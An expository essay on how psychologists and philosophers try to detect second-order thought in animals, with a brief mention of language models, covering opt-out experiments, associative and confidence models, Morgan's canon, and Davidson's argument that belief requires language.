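# Detecting second-order thought in animals and machines

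## What second-order thought is and why it is hard to see

A second-order thought is a thought about one's own thought. A person who sees that a pattern of dots is dense has a first-order thought, which is about the world. If she then judges that she is unsure whether the pattern is dense, she has a second-order thought, because it is about another of her mental states. Adult humans often have such thoughts and can talk about them. It is much less clear whether other animals have them. Psychologists have run experiments on this question since the mid-1990s with animals including dolphins, monkeys, apes, rats and pigeons. Researchers now study a version of the question in language models, the systems that produce the text in chatbots.

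One case shows the difficulty. An experimenter shows a rhesus monkey a picture and takes it away. After a delay, the monkey can take a memory test, which earns it a favourite food if it finds the same picture again, or decline the test and get a duller food for certain. In this case, the monkey declines. Hampton (2001) used a choice of this kind in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*.

There are several possible reasons the monkey declines. Perhaps pictures like this one, or delays this long, have led to poor rewards before, and the monkey has learned to avoid them. Perhaps its memory of the picture is weak, and the weakness itself triggers the response, much as low fuel turns on a warning light in a car. Or the monkey may judge that it has forgotten. It clearly has a second-order thought only in the third case, but it would make the same movement and get the same food in all three.

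An observer could learn that a picture earns little reward, but has no comparable way to tell that someone else's memory trace is weak. Hampton's 2009 review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, explains the difference with two everyday questions. A colleague asks a psychologist whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, and she has to search her memory to find out. A friend asks whether she could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, and she says yes without searching her memory, because she knows her track record. The friend could have predicted that answer about as well as she could, but he has no such way of telling whether she will remember the book's title.

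Introspection is learning about one's own current mental state by a route that outside observers do not have. The poorly rewarded picture offers no such route, since anyone with the monkey's training records could make the same choice. The weak memory trace does, and Hampton counts using it as a modest kind of introspection. The simplest mechanism he proposes is an internal flag that marks whether a memory is present but carries none of its content. In more elaborate ones, the monkey tries to recall the picture, or the occasion of seeing it, and chooses based on how well it succeeds. So "introspection" can refer to something fairly simple, and finding it in a monkey does not yet show that the monkey thinks about its memory.

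### What counts as metacognition

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student who spends most of her time on the hardest chapters, and who leaves the exam questions she is unsure of until last, is monitoring what she knows and controlling her effort. Hampton sets four requirements for a laboratory demonstration. The experimenter must be able to score the subject on a main task, and the subject's performance must vary. The subject must also show a second behaviour, such as declining a trial, that could reflect monitoring. Finally, the experimenter must check that the subject declines the trials it would tend to get wrong. Several species meet these requirements, but Hampton says explicitly that meeting them does not establish the mechanism. A student can also allocate her study time by the length of the chapters, which someone else could check for her.

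Researchers disagree about whether a monkey that declines a test because its memory trace is weak counts as metacognitive. Much of the disagreement is about what "metacognitive" means.

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that the monkey is not showing metacognition unless it in some way represents its own memory state. Human psychology defines metacognition as thinking about thinking, they argue, and a higher-level process can control another process without being about it. Attention controls perception in this way, and nobody calls attention metacognitive. The animal has to represent its own state, but it might do so without recognising the state as mental, just as a person can think "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape in the forest without recognising it as a bear.

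Carruthers and Williams offer a first-order explanation, based on thoughts about risk, for the tests in which monkeys may skip a hard discrimination. They suggest that the monkey foresees that either answer will probably lead to a boring wait with no food, dislikes that prospect, and takes the option that avoids it. They draw this explanation from research on how people make decisions and accept that monkeys decide flexibly, so evidence that the monkeys are not merely acting from conditioned habit does not refute it.

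Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, objects that defining metacognition as second-order turns a question for experiment into a question of vocabulary. She proposes procedural metacognition, which is regulating one's thinking by signals such as ease or hesitation, without representing them as mental. The evidence for it comes largely from humans. When people judge whether they will be able to remember something, they rely much on features of the processing, such as how long an answer takes to start coming or how many alternatives come up with it. They don't need to think about what the memory contains, or to think of it as a memory. Proust contrasts procedural metacognition with metarepresentation, the demanding form of second-order thought, in which one represents a mental state as a mental state. This requires concepts, of knowledge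 or belief for instance, and of oneself as the one who has them.

*Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) gives a definition somewhere between the two. It counts a control process as metacognitive only if the process uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process, which excludes most ordinary control. Its example is a population of neurons in the visual cortex whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The spread of firing rates across the population shows how far the neurons agree, and so how reliable the estimate is. If the brain uses that spread to decide how much weight to give the estimate, Shea and colleagues call it metacognition. They think many animals have this implicit kind of metacognition, and that the explicit kind, which a person can report and discuss with others, is probably unique to humans.

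These authors disagree less about the monkey's abilities than their definitions suggest. None of them claims that the monkey, when it declines a test, represents its forgetting as forgetting. They disagree about whether a signal that varies with the reliability of a memory, and that the brain uses for that reason, is therefore *about* the memory. Shea and colleagues would say it is. Carruthers and Williams would ask why it is about the memory and not just the chance of getting fed. Behaviour alone may not be able to settle that, because the memory's reliability and the chance of food rise and fall together in nearly every experiment.

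Researchers also disagree about whether metacognition has to be conscious. Comstock (2019), in *What do we need to know to know that animals are conscious*, holds that it is conscious by definition. He cannot see how anyone could think about their own thinking without being conscious of doing so, and he suspects that "implicit metacognition" is just cognition under another name. The case against him rests on control that people exercise without noticing. Shea and colleagues point to experiments in which people slow down after errors they do not know they have made, and to a neurological patient who adjusts to the difficulty of a task although she has no conscious experience of effort. Comstock could reply that this is exactly what he refuses to call metacognition. The facts are not much in doubt, and it seems more useful to use the word broadly and say each time whether consciousness is involved.

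### Why it leaves so faint a trace

Definitions aside, researchers cannot directly observe whether a monkey judges that it has forgotten. They can observe only what it does, such as touching something, waiting, looking again or walking away, and a first-order cause could produce any of these. Hampton adds, from learning theory, that once an animal can use a private assessment of its memory as a cue, that assessment may govern behaviour by the same rules as a light on the cage wall. If he is right, declining a test will look the same whichever cue produced it. Researchers therefore have to work by elimination, arranging conditions in which the public cues are useless and seeing whether the animal still declines sensibly. The strength of this argument depends on how completely they have listed the alternatives, and Hampton says that his own list is probably incomplete.

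A second-order thought may also have no observable effect. Comstock imagines reading an unfamiliar phrase and being unsure what it means. He might read the next line in the same way whether or not he stops to consider if he ever knew the definition. Similarly, an animal could know that it is unsure and still take the test because it is hungry or likes the better food. Comstock also separates three factors that the rate of declining tests does not distinguish. One person may be better than another at telling dense patterns from sparse ones but worse at judging when she is right, and some people are more confident than others about everything.

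Researchers have mostly got round this problem with human subjects by asking them. People can say whether they remember something, and psychologists have based much of their classification of human memory on the difference between memories that people can report and memories that affect behaviour without their knowing. Animals can't give such reports. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) suggests that declining a test may do the same job as saying "I do not remember". It may, but unlike the sentence, the monkey's response has no part that refers to memory, so it leaves open what the monkey thinks.

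The human yardstick has its own weakness. People who take the same tests as monkeys often explain that they skipped a trial because they were aware of being unsure. Carruthers and Williams reply that people interpret their own behaviour as readily as they interpret other people's, and would give this explanation afterwards whether or not any such awareness had guided them. Being uncertain can make a person skip a trial. Being aware of the uncertainty is something extra, and may have played no part. (Some philosophers go further and argue that without language there could be no second-order thought at all.)

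### Morgan's canon and the opposite error

When more than one explanation fits, comparative psychologists often apply Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set down in 1894. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Morgan was thinking of cases like a dog that opens a latched gate with its nose. His contemporaries were quick to credit the dog with reasoning, though it might have learned the trick by trial and error.

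Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes several versions of the rule, two of which matter for the monkey. On the stronger version, we should accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data, and so conclude that the monkey has no thought about its memory, while on the weaker version we should only refrain from accepting the higher explanation, and so conclude nothing yet. Morgan went back and forth between the two. Fitzpatrick's example of the stronger version is a 2008 paper in which Carruthers refuses to attribute metacognition to animals because first-order explanations of the results are available.

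Defenders of the stronger version argue that first-order processes are common in nature, while metacognition is demanding and therefore probably rare. Fitzpatrick answers that nobody yet knows how rare metacognition is, and that rarity is a poor argument when the animal is closely related to a species known to have it. Appeals to simplicity do not help much either, because they can support either side. If monkeys and humans behave alike, one mechanism inherited from a common ancestor is a simpler evolutionary explanation than two that arose separately.

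Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with Evidentialism, the rule that we should endorse an explanation only if the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether they are higher or lower. This looks like the better rule for second-order thought. A sufficiently ingenious critic can nearly always construct a first-order explanation, so the strong canon would decide most cases before anyone ran the experiment. Evidentialism also leaves room for substantive sceptical arguments. Carruthers and Williams argue that if metacognition were ancient in the primate line, natural selection should have made humans good at it, because humans depend so much on learning. Yet they note that people judge their own minds with only weak accuracy and develop the skill late in childhood. This argument carries some weight, but not much, since a trait can persist for a very long time without improving, as they allow.

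The opposite of the error Morgan worried about is to deny an animal a capacity because the test missed it. This nearly happened with capuchin monkeys. In 2009 Michael Beran and colleagues found that capuchins, unlike macaques, made no adaptive use of an option to skip difficult trials, which seemed to mark a boundary between primates with metacognition and primates without. Carruthers and a colleague, J. Brendan Ritchie, proposed that capuchins might mind risk less. With two possible answers, a guess is right half the time, so there is little reason to skip. In 2016 Beran's group gave capuchins a version with six items, in which a guess succeeds less than one time in five, and the monkeys began to skip the hard trials. Their earlier failure had depended on the odds. Carruthers and Williams take this as support for their account in terms of risk, so they still do not credit capuchins with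 metacognition.

The same doubt applies to other species. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, reports that the evidence from pigeons and dogs is comparatively weak, but warns that this may be because researchers have studied them less or used tests that suit them badly. He would not conclude that the species really differ until those possibilities are ruled out.

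### The link with consciousness

The question matters beyond psychology because one family of theories makes consciousness depend on second-order states. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Carruthers and Gennaro (2026) trace the idea to the fact that much perception seems to be unconscious. A driver lost in conversation must have seen the road, or the car would have crashed, yet afterwards has no sense of having seen it. Higher-order theorists say the seeing was unconscious because the driver was not aware of it. David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious when it actually causes, without conscious inference, a thought that one is in that state. Carruthers, in work published between 1996 and 2005, required only that the state be available to cause such a thought. (On these theories the higher-order thought is itself usually unconscious,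 which fits poorly with Comstock's definition.) If a theory of this kind is true, an animal that could not form higher-order representations of its own states would have no conscious experiences, including pain. First-order theorists such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye hold instead that an experience is conscious if its fine-grained content is available to the processes that guide thought and action, so a monkey could feel pain even if it could not judge that it had forgotten a picture.

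## Formal models: how a simple rule can look like self-knowledge

In an opt-out test such as Hampton's, the animal may decline a trial. Psychologists usually look for two results. The animal should decline more often as the trials get harder, and it should show an accuracy advantage, doing better on trials it chose to take than on trials it had to take, especially hard ones. They reason that an animal that knows when it doesn't know will skip trials it would have got wrong, which it can't do on forced trials. A short calculation shows that a much simpler process can also produce the accuracy advantage, although *Metacognition in animals* (Crystal and Foote, 2009) reports that for some years researchers believed only metacognition could.

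### A rule that passes both tests

Suppose a subject has to judge whether patterns of dots are sparse or dense. Let s be a pattern's density, on a scale where dense patterns are above zero and sparse ones below. The subject's percept is x = s + noise, where the noise is drawn on each trial from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The subject answers "dense" if x is above 0.5, answers "sparse" if x is below −0.5, and declines to answer if x is in between. When it isn't allowed to decline, it answers "dense" if x is above zero and "sparse" if x is below.

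On a hard pattern with s = 0.5, x comes out above 0.5 on half the trials, and the subject answers correctly. On 16% of trials x falls below −0.5 and it answers wrongly. It declines the other 34%. It is therefore right on 50 of every 66 trials it takes, or 76%. When it has to answer every time, it is right whenever x is above zero, which happens on 69% of trials. The same arithmetic works for easier patterns:

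| Density s | Trials declined | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard) | 34% | 69% | 76% |
| 1 | 24% | 84% | 91% |
| 2 (easy) | 6% | 98% | 99% |

The subject passes both tests. It declines hard patterns more often, and being able to decline raises its accuracy by about seven percentage points on the harder patterns and by less than two on the easiest. It declines the hard trials on which noise has left x close to zero, and it would be right on only 56% of those if it had to answer. Yet the subject reads only x and has no information about its own reliability.

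The accuracy advantage does rule out the possibility that the subject declines trials based only on the pattern's true density, which an observer could measure just as well. If a subject declined 34% of the hard patterns this way, it would be dropping them at random, because they all have the same density, and its accuracy would stay at 69%. It would show an advantage if the experimenter pooled easy and hard patterns. To gain accuracy at a fixed density, a subject needs information that varies from trial to trial, such as the noise in x, and no outside observer has that information.

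So x is private, but it is still information about the pattern. Crystal and Foote make the same point about memory. The strength of a memory trace is internal to the animal, but so is every other representation it has. If being internal were enough, picking out the remembered picture would count as metacognition.

### Response strengths

J. David Smith, a psychologist who had run some of the first experiments on animal metacognition, published a model of this kind with three co-authors in 2008, built from ordinary principles of learning. Each response has a strength, and on each trial the animal makes the strongest response. The strength of "dense" is greatest for the densest patterns and fades exponentially towards the middle of the scale, and "sparse" does the same from the other end. Declining has the same modest strength for every pattern, because the animal has sometimes earned a reward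 by it regardless of the pattern.

This model easily produces the rule above. Let the strength of "dense" be 1 when x is 3, and let it shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each unit below that. At x = 0.5 it is e^(−2.5), or about 0.08. If declining has a constant strength of 0.08, "dense" wins above 0.5, "sparse" wins below −0.5, and declining wins in between, without the animal having to learn which patterns are hard.

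This makes the model hard to rule out. Experimenters had mostly guarded against the possibility that animals learn to decline *particular* stimuli. Crystal and Foote, who had reported metacognition in rats two years earlier, accept that Smith's 2008 model explains their result. They also review the usual safeguards and find that most do not rule it out.

One safeguard is to test the animal on new stimuli. But the animal keeps any constant tendency to decline, and if it has already learned to classify the new stimuli, its answers will also be weakest in the middle of the new scale. Another safeguard is to give no reward for declining. But in these experiments an error often leads to a twenty-second wait, so declining can still bring the next chance of food sooner. Crystal and Foote simulated a task with one pellet for a right answer, a wait for a wrong one and nothing for declining. Food per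 minute still peaked at a certain strength of the tendency to decline, so an animal could learn that strength from the food alone.

Some experimenters have also delayed all feedback until the end of a block of trials and shuffled its order. Crystal and Foote reply that if the animal still learns to tell sparse from dense, its answers have acquired strengths, which is all the model requires. For memory tests, they replace the percept with a fading memory trace. A monkey that declines the test when the experimenter has shown no picture may only be responding to the very weak trace of the picture from the previous trial.

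A monkey tested with delayed feedback fits the model less well, because it declined most often at densities somewhat sparser than the model implies. Smith's group took this as strong evidence that the monkey was monitoring uncertainty. Crystal and Foote explain the result by adding a bias term. This is normal, but a term added after seeing the data could account for almost any small misfit, so the improved fit doesn't support the model.

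John Staddon and Jérémie Jozefowiez reached a similar position with their Behavioral Economic Model, which they fitted to the same rat data. In this model, the animal has learned how much reward each response brings for each percept, and it chooses the response that brings the most. The rats earned six pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining. Guessing would average three pellets, the same as declining, so a rat that cared only about the number of pellets would never have a reason to decline. A reward-based model therefore has to add something, such as a preference for guaranteed rewards.

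### Hampton's four kinds of mechanism

Hampton, whose requirements for a demonstration of metacognition all concern behaviour, also sorts the possible mechanisms by what controls the decision to decline.

The simplest rule is to decline when a cue appears that has often gone with failure, such as a certain stimulus density or delay. The cue need not be part of the task. A noise in the room or an itch could distract the animal and also become its signal to decline. To rule out such cues, the experimenter changes the stimuli and conditions and checks whether the animal still declines the right trials immediately.

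The animal can also produce the cue itself. Monkeys often look back and forth between the options when they don't know the answer, and animals are generally slower on trials they get wrong. An animal could learn to decline whenever it has hesitated, and the hesitation need not involve any thought about not knowing. *Explaining distortions in metacognition with an attractor network model of decision uncertainty* (2021) describes a simulated network in which differences in response time make confidence lower for errors. The network's uncertainty signal does not itself distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but wrong answers take longer, which gives the signal more time to build up. Hampton's remedy is to make the animal choose whether to take the test before seeing it, when it has had nothing to hesitate over.

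Another possibility is what Hampton calls response competition. If the option to decline is on the screen together with the answers, an animal with a strong inclination to answer will do so at once, while an animal without one is more likely to touch the decline option because no other response comes first. Separating the decision to decline from the choice of an answer in time removes this competition. The remaining class is introspection, in which the animal's cue is its own uncertainty or the weakness of its memory.

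When the subject in the calculation sees all three options together, its behavior is a case of response competition. If a monkey has to choose whether to take the test before seeing it, the equivalent rule is to decline whenever the memory trace is weak. Hampton counts this as introspection, but Crystal and Foote consider it a low-level alternative to metacognition because the trace represents the picture, not the monkey's knowledge of it.

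### Competing beliefs and desires

Carruthers's 2008 paper gives a first-order account in terms of beliefs and desires that vary in strength. All of the beliefs are about the world.

Suppose a monkey believes to degree 0.55 that a pattern is dense and to degree 0.45 that it is sparse. It wants food, valued at +1, and dislikes the wait after an error, valued at −1. It also believes that declining will bring up a new pattern, which is worth 0.2 to it. Answering "dense" is then worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, less than the 0.2 for declining, so it declines. If it believed to degree 0.8 that the pattern was dense, answering would be worth 0.60, and it would answer. With these values, it declines whenever its stronger belief is below 0.6. Since that belief's strength depends on x, the monkey again declines in a band around zero.

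This monkey is uncertain, but the strength of a belief is a property of the belief, much as loudness is a property of a sound. That strength can affect what the monkey does even though the monkey has no belief about it.

This account can explain some cases that are hard to explain by conditioning. If the wait after an error became twice as unpleasant, the value of answering with a belief of 0.65 would fall from 0.30 to −0.05. A monkey that understood the new penalty could start declining such patterns immediately, whereas a response strength would have to change through experience. However, an opt-out test can hardly refute the account. To do so, an experimenter would need a case in which beliefs about the world and beliefs about the monkey's own state lead to different choices.

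### When a good estimate is worth its cost

All these accounts assume the animal has some way of telling good prospects from bad ones. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) uses a simulation to find out when natural selection would favor a better way of doing this.

Each of Watson's simulated agents makes 100 decisions in its life. It can decline and receive 1 point, or attempt a task and receive a larger reward if it succeeds. The chance of success changes from one decision to the next, and the agent estimates it with some error. An agent inherits two traits. One, which Watson calls metacognition, makes the estimates more accurate but reduces the agent's points. The other is a bias that the agent adds to every estimate, so a strongly biased agent attempts nearly everything or declines nearly everything. The agent attempts the task if its estimate multiplied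 by the reward is more than 1. Agents with more points have more offspring, with small mutations.

Watson ran 240 combinations of average success, variation in success, reward and cost, and repeated each 36 times. Accurate estimation evolved when the chance of success varied a lot, and most strongly when the task was hard but the reward was high. When success was predictable, agents relied on bias alone, and evolved to attempt easy tasks and decline hard ones.

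On hard, high-reward tasks, an attempt earns 1 point on average, the same as declining, if the average chance of success is one in four and the reward is 4. No fixed habit beats any other, so an agent can only gain by recognising when the task is easier than usual. On easy, high-reward tasks, moderate metacognition evolved alongside a bias towards attempting. This seemed puzzling until Watson fixed metacognition at different levels and found that agents earned about the same at every level, so selection was hardly acting on the trait.

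These results concern the value of an accurate estimate and don't establish what the agents are estimating. Watson deliberately assumes that the opt-out test can be a valid measure of metacognition, but grants that the outcome would probably be the same if the agents were estimating the size of the reward, which would be much less clearly metacognitive. So the simulation can help predict which species will do well in opt-out tests, but it gives no reason to prefer a second-order explanation when they do.

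### What a good fit can show

Response-strength models have greatly influenced the field. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, report that reviewers and editors have recommended rejecting papers because an associative model (one based on learned links between stimuli, responses and rewards) fitted the data. One distinguished colleague told them that seeing such models work had been a conversion experience. Smith helped start this kind of modelling, and the paper is partly a criticism of his own earlier work.

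Smith and colleagues fitted two models, each with two adjustable numbers, to the choices of one macaque in a sparse-dense task with an option to decline. In the response-strength model, the numbers set how steeply the strength of the answers fades and how strong the tendency to decline is. In the "metacognitive" model, the monkey monitors its uncertainty, places two confidence criteria on the density scale, and declines whenever its percept falls between them. The adjustable numbers are the positions of the criteria. The response-strength model missed the monkey's response rates by about 0.019 on average, and the metacognitive model by 0.014.

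They then fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, and the two differed by only 0.0013 on average. They also simulated seventeen subjects, each with a wider region of uncertainty than the last. The response-strength model could match all of them, and the strength it assigned to declining rose with the width of the region.

The earlier example shows why. A constant strength of 0.08 crosses the curve for "dense" at 0.5 and the curve for "sparse" at −0.5. One researcher can describe the animal by the height of the line and another by the two points where it crosses the curves, and they will predict the same behaviour. (The seventeen simulated subjects all had criteria at equal distances from the middle. For lopsided criteria, the two curves would have to fade at different rates.)

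So neither fit shows how the monkey solved the task. Smith and colleagues say that researchers who think otherwise are affirming the consequent. If the monkey learned by association, an associative model will fit its behaviour, but a good fit does not mean that it learned by association, just as a wet street does not mean that it has rained. They make the same point about the metacognitive model.

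Crystal and Foote prefer the associative model for a different reason. They appeal to Morgan's canon and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the more complex process. But they say that if some new task could be explained only by metacognition, they would reinterpret the older results as metacognition too.

Smith and colleagues answer, much as Fitzpatrick does, that either side can claim simplicity. They argue that a single capacity for monitoring uncertainty would explain results from perception, memory and foraging, while associative theorists have kept proposing new cues as experiments ruled out the old ones. This criticism is fair for some of the debate but weaker against the 2008 model, which uses the same constant tendency to decline in nearly every task.

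Models can help decide between explanations when they make predictions that could fail. Smith and colleagues give an example from research on categories. According to one theory, monkeys store every example of a category separately and compare new items with all of them. Even a perfectly typical new item cannot be close to every stored example, so monkeys should occasionally reject it. But the monkey they describe accepted typical items as often as it could, and the model's predictions were consistently off by about 10%.

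### Doubting a choice already made

In *Self-evaluation of decision-making* (2017), Fleming and Daw found a prediction of this kind for metacognition. They compared several models of a subject that makes a choice and then states its confidence, meaning the probability that the choice was right.

In their first-order model, the subject uses the same evidence for its answer and its confidence. Suppose half the patterns are dense, with s = 1, and half are sparse, with s = −1, and the noise is as before. If x is 0.5, Bayes's rule gives a 73% chance that the pattern is dense, so the subject answers "dense" with 73% confidence. If x is −0.5, it answers "sparse" with the same confidence. Its confidence is lowest, at 50%, when x is zero. The subject always gives the answer that the evidence favours, so it can't use that evidence to conclude that the answer is probably wrong.

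In their second-order model, the choice depends on one noisy signal, X_act, and confidence depends on another, X_conf. The two signals are correlated but not identical. When the subject judges its confidence it has no access to X_act, but it knows X_conf and it knows which answer it gave. It works out the probability that the pattern was dense from

P(dense | X_conf, answer) ∝ P(dense | X_conf) × P(answer | X_conf, dense).

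The first factor on the right is the evidence X_conf gives about the pattern. The second is the probability that the subject would have given this answer if the pattern were dense. Fleming and Daw point out that a person who had taken their own look at the pattern would do the same calculation to judge someone else's answer.

Suppose both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The subject answers "dense", and then X_conf comes out at −1. That value alone gives a 12% chance that the pattern is dense. But given this X_conf, the subject would have answered "dense" 40% of the time if the pattern were dense and only 11% of the time if it were sparse, so the answer is some evidence that the pattern is dense. Combining X_conf with the answer gives a confidence of 34%, so the subject judges that its choice is more likely wrong than right, which an ideal first-order observer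 cannot do.

If X_conf had been zero, favouring neither answer, the subject would have been 69% confident, because its choices are usually right. When the two signals are equally noisy, a higher correlation between them makes the subject worse at detecting its errors. As the correlation approaches 1, X_conf becomes a copy of X_act and the subject can no longer detect its errors at all.

The model also allows confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than choices distinguish the stimuli. This should not happen if confidence and choices come from the same evidence. Maniscalco and Lau, who developed the standard way of comparing the two, suggested that apparent cases might be artefacts of estimation. Fleming and Daw reply that such cases routinely appear in human data.

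People notice many of their own errors in simple laboratory tasks, sometimes almost immediately, so the simplest first-order model cannot fully explain human behaviour. Instead of using a separate confidence signal, the brain may keep processing evidence after the choice. Fleming and Daw call this the post-decisional model. Suppose x is 0.3 and the subject answers "dense", and then another sample of evidence arrives at −1. The total is now −0.7, which makes the pattern 80% likely to be sparse, and confidence in "dense" falls to 20%. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, hold that confidence and error detection both rely on this kind of further processing within the systems that made the decision.

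Learning could produce a similar result. Fleming and Daw discuss a neural network model by Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles, which learns through reward and punishment how good each action is in each situation. After training, an action that doesn't suit the situation produces an error signal, even though the network doesn't infer how it came to choose that action.

Fleming and Daw's model is "second-order" in the sense that the subject infers something about its own decision process, which the subject in the first calculation did not do. The subject does not have to represent that process as mental, or think of it as its own. In a later article in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Fleming writes that confidence of this kind depends on people's models of the world and of their own cognitive system. Those models may be inaccurate, which would explain why confidence sometimes doesn't match performance.

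### Why it takes a special experiment

An ordinary opt-out test cannot show that an animal's confidence in its answer is below 50%, because an animal that opts out has not given an answer. To detect such low confidence, the experimenter has to let the animal answer first and then offer an option worth taking only if the answer is probably wrong, such as a chance to switch.

Some measures taken after the choice don't help either. Confidence often rises with the strength of the stimulus when people or animals are right and falls with it when they are wrong, so the two lines on a graph form part of an X. The subject that only reads x produces the same pattern if it has to answer every trial and its confidence follows the distance of x from the boundary, so the pattern doesn't establish that a subject has recognised its errors. On correct answers, that distance averages 1.0 when s is 0.5 and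 2.1 when s is 2. On errors it shrinks from 0.64 to 0.37, because it takes a lot of noise to push x across the boundary when the stimulus is strong, and x seldom goes far beyond it. Fleming and Daw found the pattern in all three of their models. The same ambiguity affects work on language models, to which *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026) applies both Smith's paradigm and an analysis of the X-pattern.

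Fleming and Daw propose changing the order of the questions to distinguish a separate confidence signal from later evidence. Some subjects choose and then rate their confidence, while others rate their confidence in the answer they would give and then choose. In the second-order model the choice is informative, so the confidence ratings of subjects who choose first should distinguish right answers from wrong ones more sharply and be lower overall. The other two models predict no difference, as long as no further evidence arrives after the choice.

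While revising their paper, Fleming and Daw came across data from an experiment of this kind, in which Marta Siedlecka and colleagues had asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. The confidence ratings of people who decided first did separate right from wrong answers more sharply. Their ratings were also lower overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

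This supports the second-order model but isn't decisive. People who rate their confidence after choosing may also have had longer to think, which would make their ratings more accurate under the post-decisional model too. Another study also found more accurate confidence after a choice, but the evidence stayed available afterwards, and Peter Kvam and colleagues attributed the effect to a change in how people processed it. A decisive experiment would have to give both groups the same evidence and the same time to use it.

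Fitting more models to existing data is unlikely to replace such an experiment. *Modality independent or modality specific?* (2023) tested popular models on twelve people's confidence judgements and found that those based on a scaled measure of evidence strength did best for both sights and sounds. But according to *Toward 'Computational-Rationality' Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition* (2023), even comprehensive comparisons of confidence models have contradicted each other. In its own comparison, only one model did clearly worse than the rest, and none matched people's confidence ratings well. Which model fits best depends heavily on the conditions tested.

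## Arguments about whether second-order thought needs a language

In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, the subject can use two noisy signals, and no words, to conclude that its own choice was probably wrong. Some philosophers nevertheless argue that a creature without language could not have second-order thoughts. Their claim is easily confused with the claim that observers cannot recognise a creature's second-order thoughts unless they share a language with it.

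Detecting second-order thought could require language even if having it doesn't, and the reverse is also possible. A monkey might judge that it has forgotten a picture, but everything it goes on to do might also fit a first-order explanation. Only a report could then settle the matter, and the monkey can't give one, so nobody could tell that it had the thought. If second-order thought did require having learned a language, neuroscientists might still find a pattern of brain activity that reliably goes with it. They could then recognise a second-order thought in a woman whose language none of them speaks.

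So animals' lack of language limits what observers can find out about their thoughts. Showing that it also limits what animals can think requires a further argument, and Donald Davidson and José Luis Bermúdez have each offered one.

### Davidson's argument from error

Davidson, an American philosopher who died in 2003, gave his argument mainly in a 1982 paper called "Rational Animals". It is about propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is the case. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reconstructs it in detail. In outline it runs:

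1. A creature that hopes, fears or intends anything must also have beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must grasp that a belief can be wrong.
4. It can grasp this only by communicating with another speaker, whose words it interprets.

It follows that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes at all, not just no second-order thoughts. If Davidson is right, a monkey doesn't even believe that a pattern is dense. Carruthers uses the monkey's beliefs and desires about the world to explain why it declines a trial, so his explanation would fail along with the metacognitive one.

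Davidson illustrates error with a coin. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, reaches in, and is surprised to find nothing. He now sees that his belief differed from the facts, so he has the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what he thinks. A creature without this idea may react to the world in complicated ways, but on Davidson's view it has no beliefs about it. Murphy's teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, add the example of the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp, so male wasps try to mate with it. A man who did something similar might have a false belief and later discover that it was false, but the wasp is only reacting to the lip.

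Davidson uses an analogy with surveying to explain why another speaker is necessary. Someone bolted to the ground could see objects but would have no use for the idea of how far away they are. If he can move, he can sight an object from both ends of a measured line and calculate its distance. Another speaker similarly gives a thinker a second point of view on the world. In Ludwig's account, an interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about her surroundings and largely rational. Sometimes he can't fully maintain both assumptions, and he makes the best sense of her by deciding that she is mistaken about something. Interpreting her therefore gives him a use for the concept of a false belief.

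Many critics reject the inference from having beliefs to having the concept of belief. Pompe-Alama (2015), in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, allows that a creature may need the concept to recognise that it has beliefs, but doubts that it needs the concept just to believe something. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that Davidson uses "concept of belief" in different senses. If having the concept means understanding that other people can have false beliefs, which children usually show in tests at three or four, then younger children have no beliefs, which is implausible. If it means only having some idea of an objective world, perhaps every believer needs the concept, but it is doubtful that acquiring it requires language. The argument would be invalid if it relied on the undemanding sense at one step and the demanding sense at the next.

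This objection supports the view that first-order thought is possible without language, but it gives little support to the same view about second-order thought. A creature that judges one of its own beliefs to be doubtful, and represents it as a belief, clearly needs a concept of belief. Whether such thoughts need a language therefore depends on whether having that concept requires one.

Ludwig questions that step too. He imagines someone who thinks she sees a man on a hillside and walks closer. Two minutes later she sees only a tree in the same place. Men don't turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs, and she can make sense of what happened by thinking that she was wrong before. Both points of view are hers, at different times, and no other speaker is involved. Ludwig also suggests that a creature might recognise another's point of view without sharing a language with it,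 much as people explain what animals do by what the animals believe.

The hillside example shows that a creature living alone would have a use for the concept of a false belief, whereas Davidson's argument required that it have none. The example doesn't show that the creature would ever acquire the concept. As Ludwig accepts, it could stop believing there is a man and start believing there is a tree. Davidson presented the surveying analogy in 1982 as a way to persuade readers, not as a proof. His argument therefore leaves open whether a creature without language could have second-order thoughts.

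### Why a shared language helps observers

Davidson also raised a difficulty about recognising thoughts, and it survives these objections. Couto (2022) explains it with a dog called Fido, who wags his tail when his owner comes home. It seems natural to say Fido believes that his owner is home. But if his owner is also the President of the United States and the tallest man in the neighbourhood, the wagging fits equally well with believing that the President is home, or that the tallest man is. A person could believe one of these things without believing the others, and we could ask her which, but we can't ask Fido. Believing that one's owner is home also seems to require other beliefs, about owners and homes for instance, and we can't ask him about those either.

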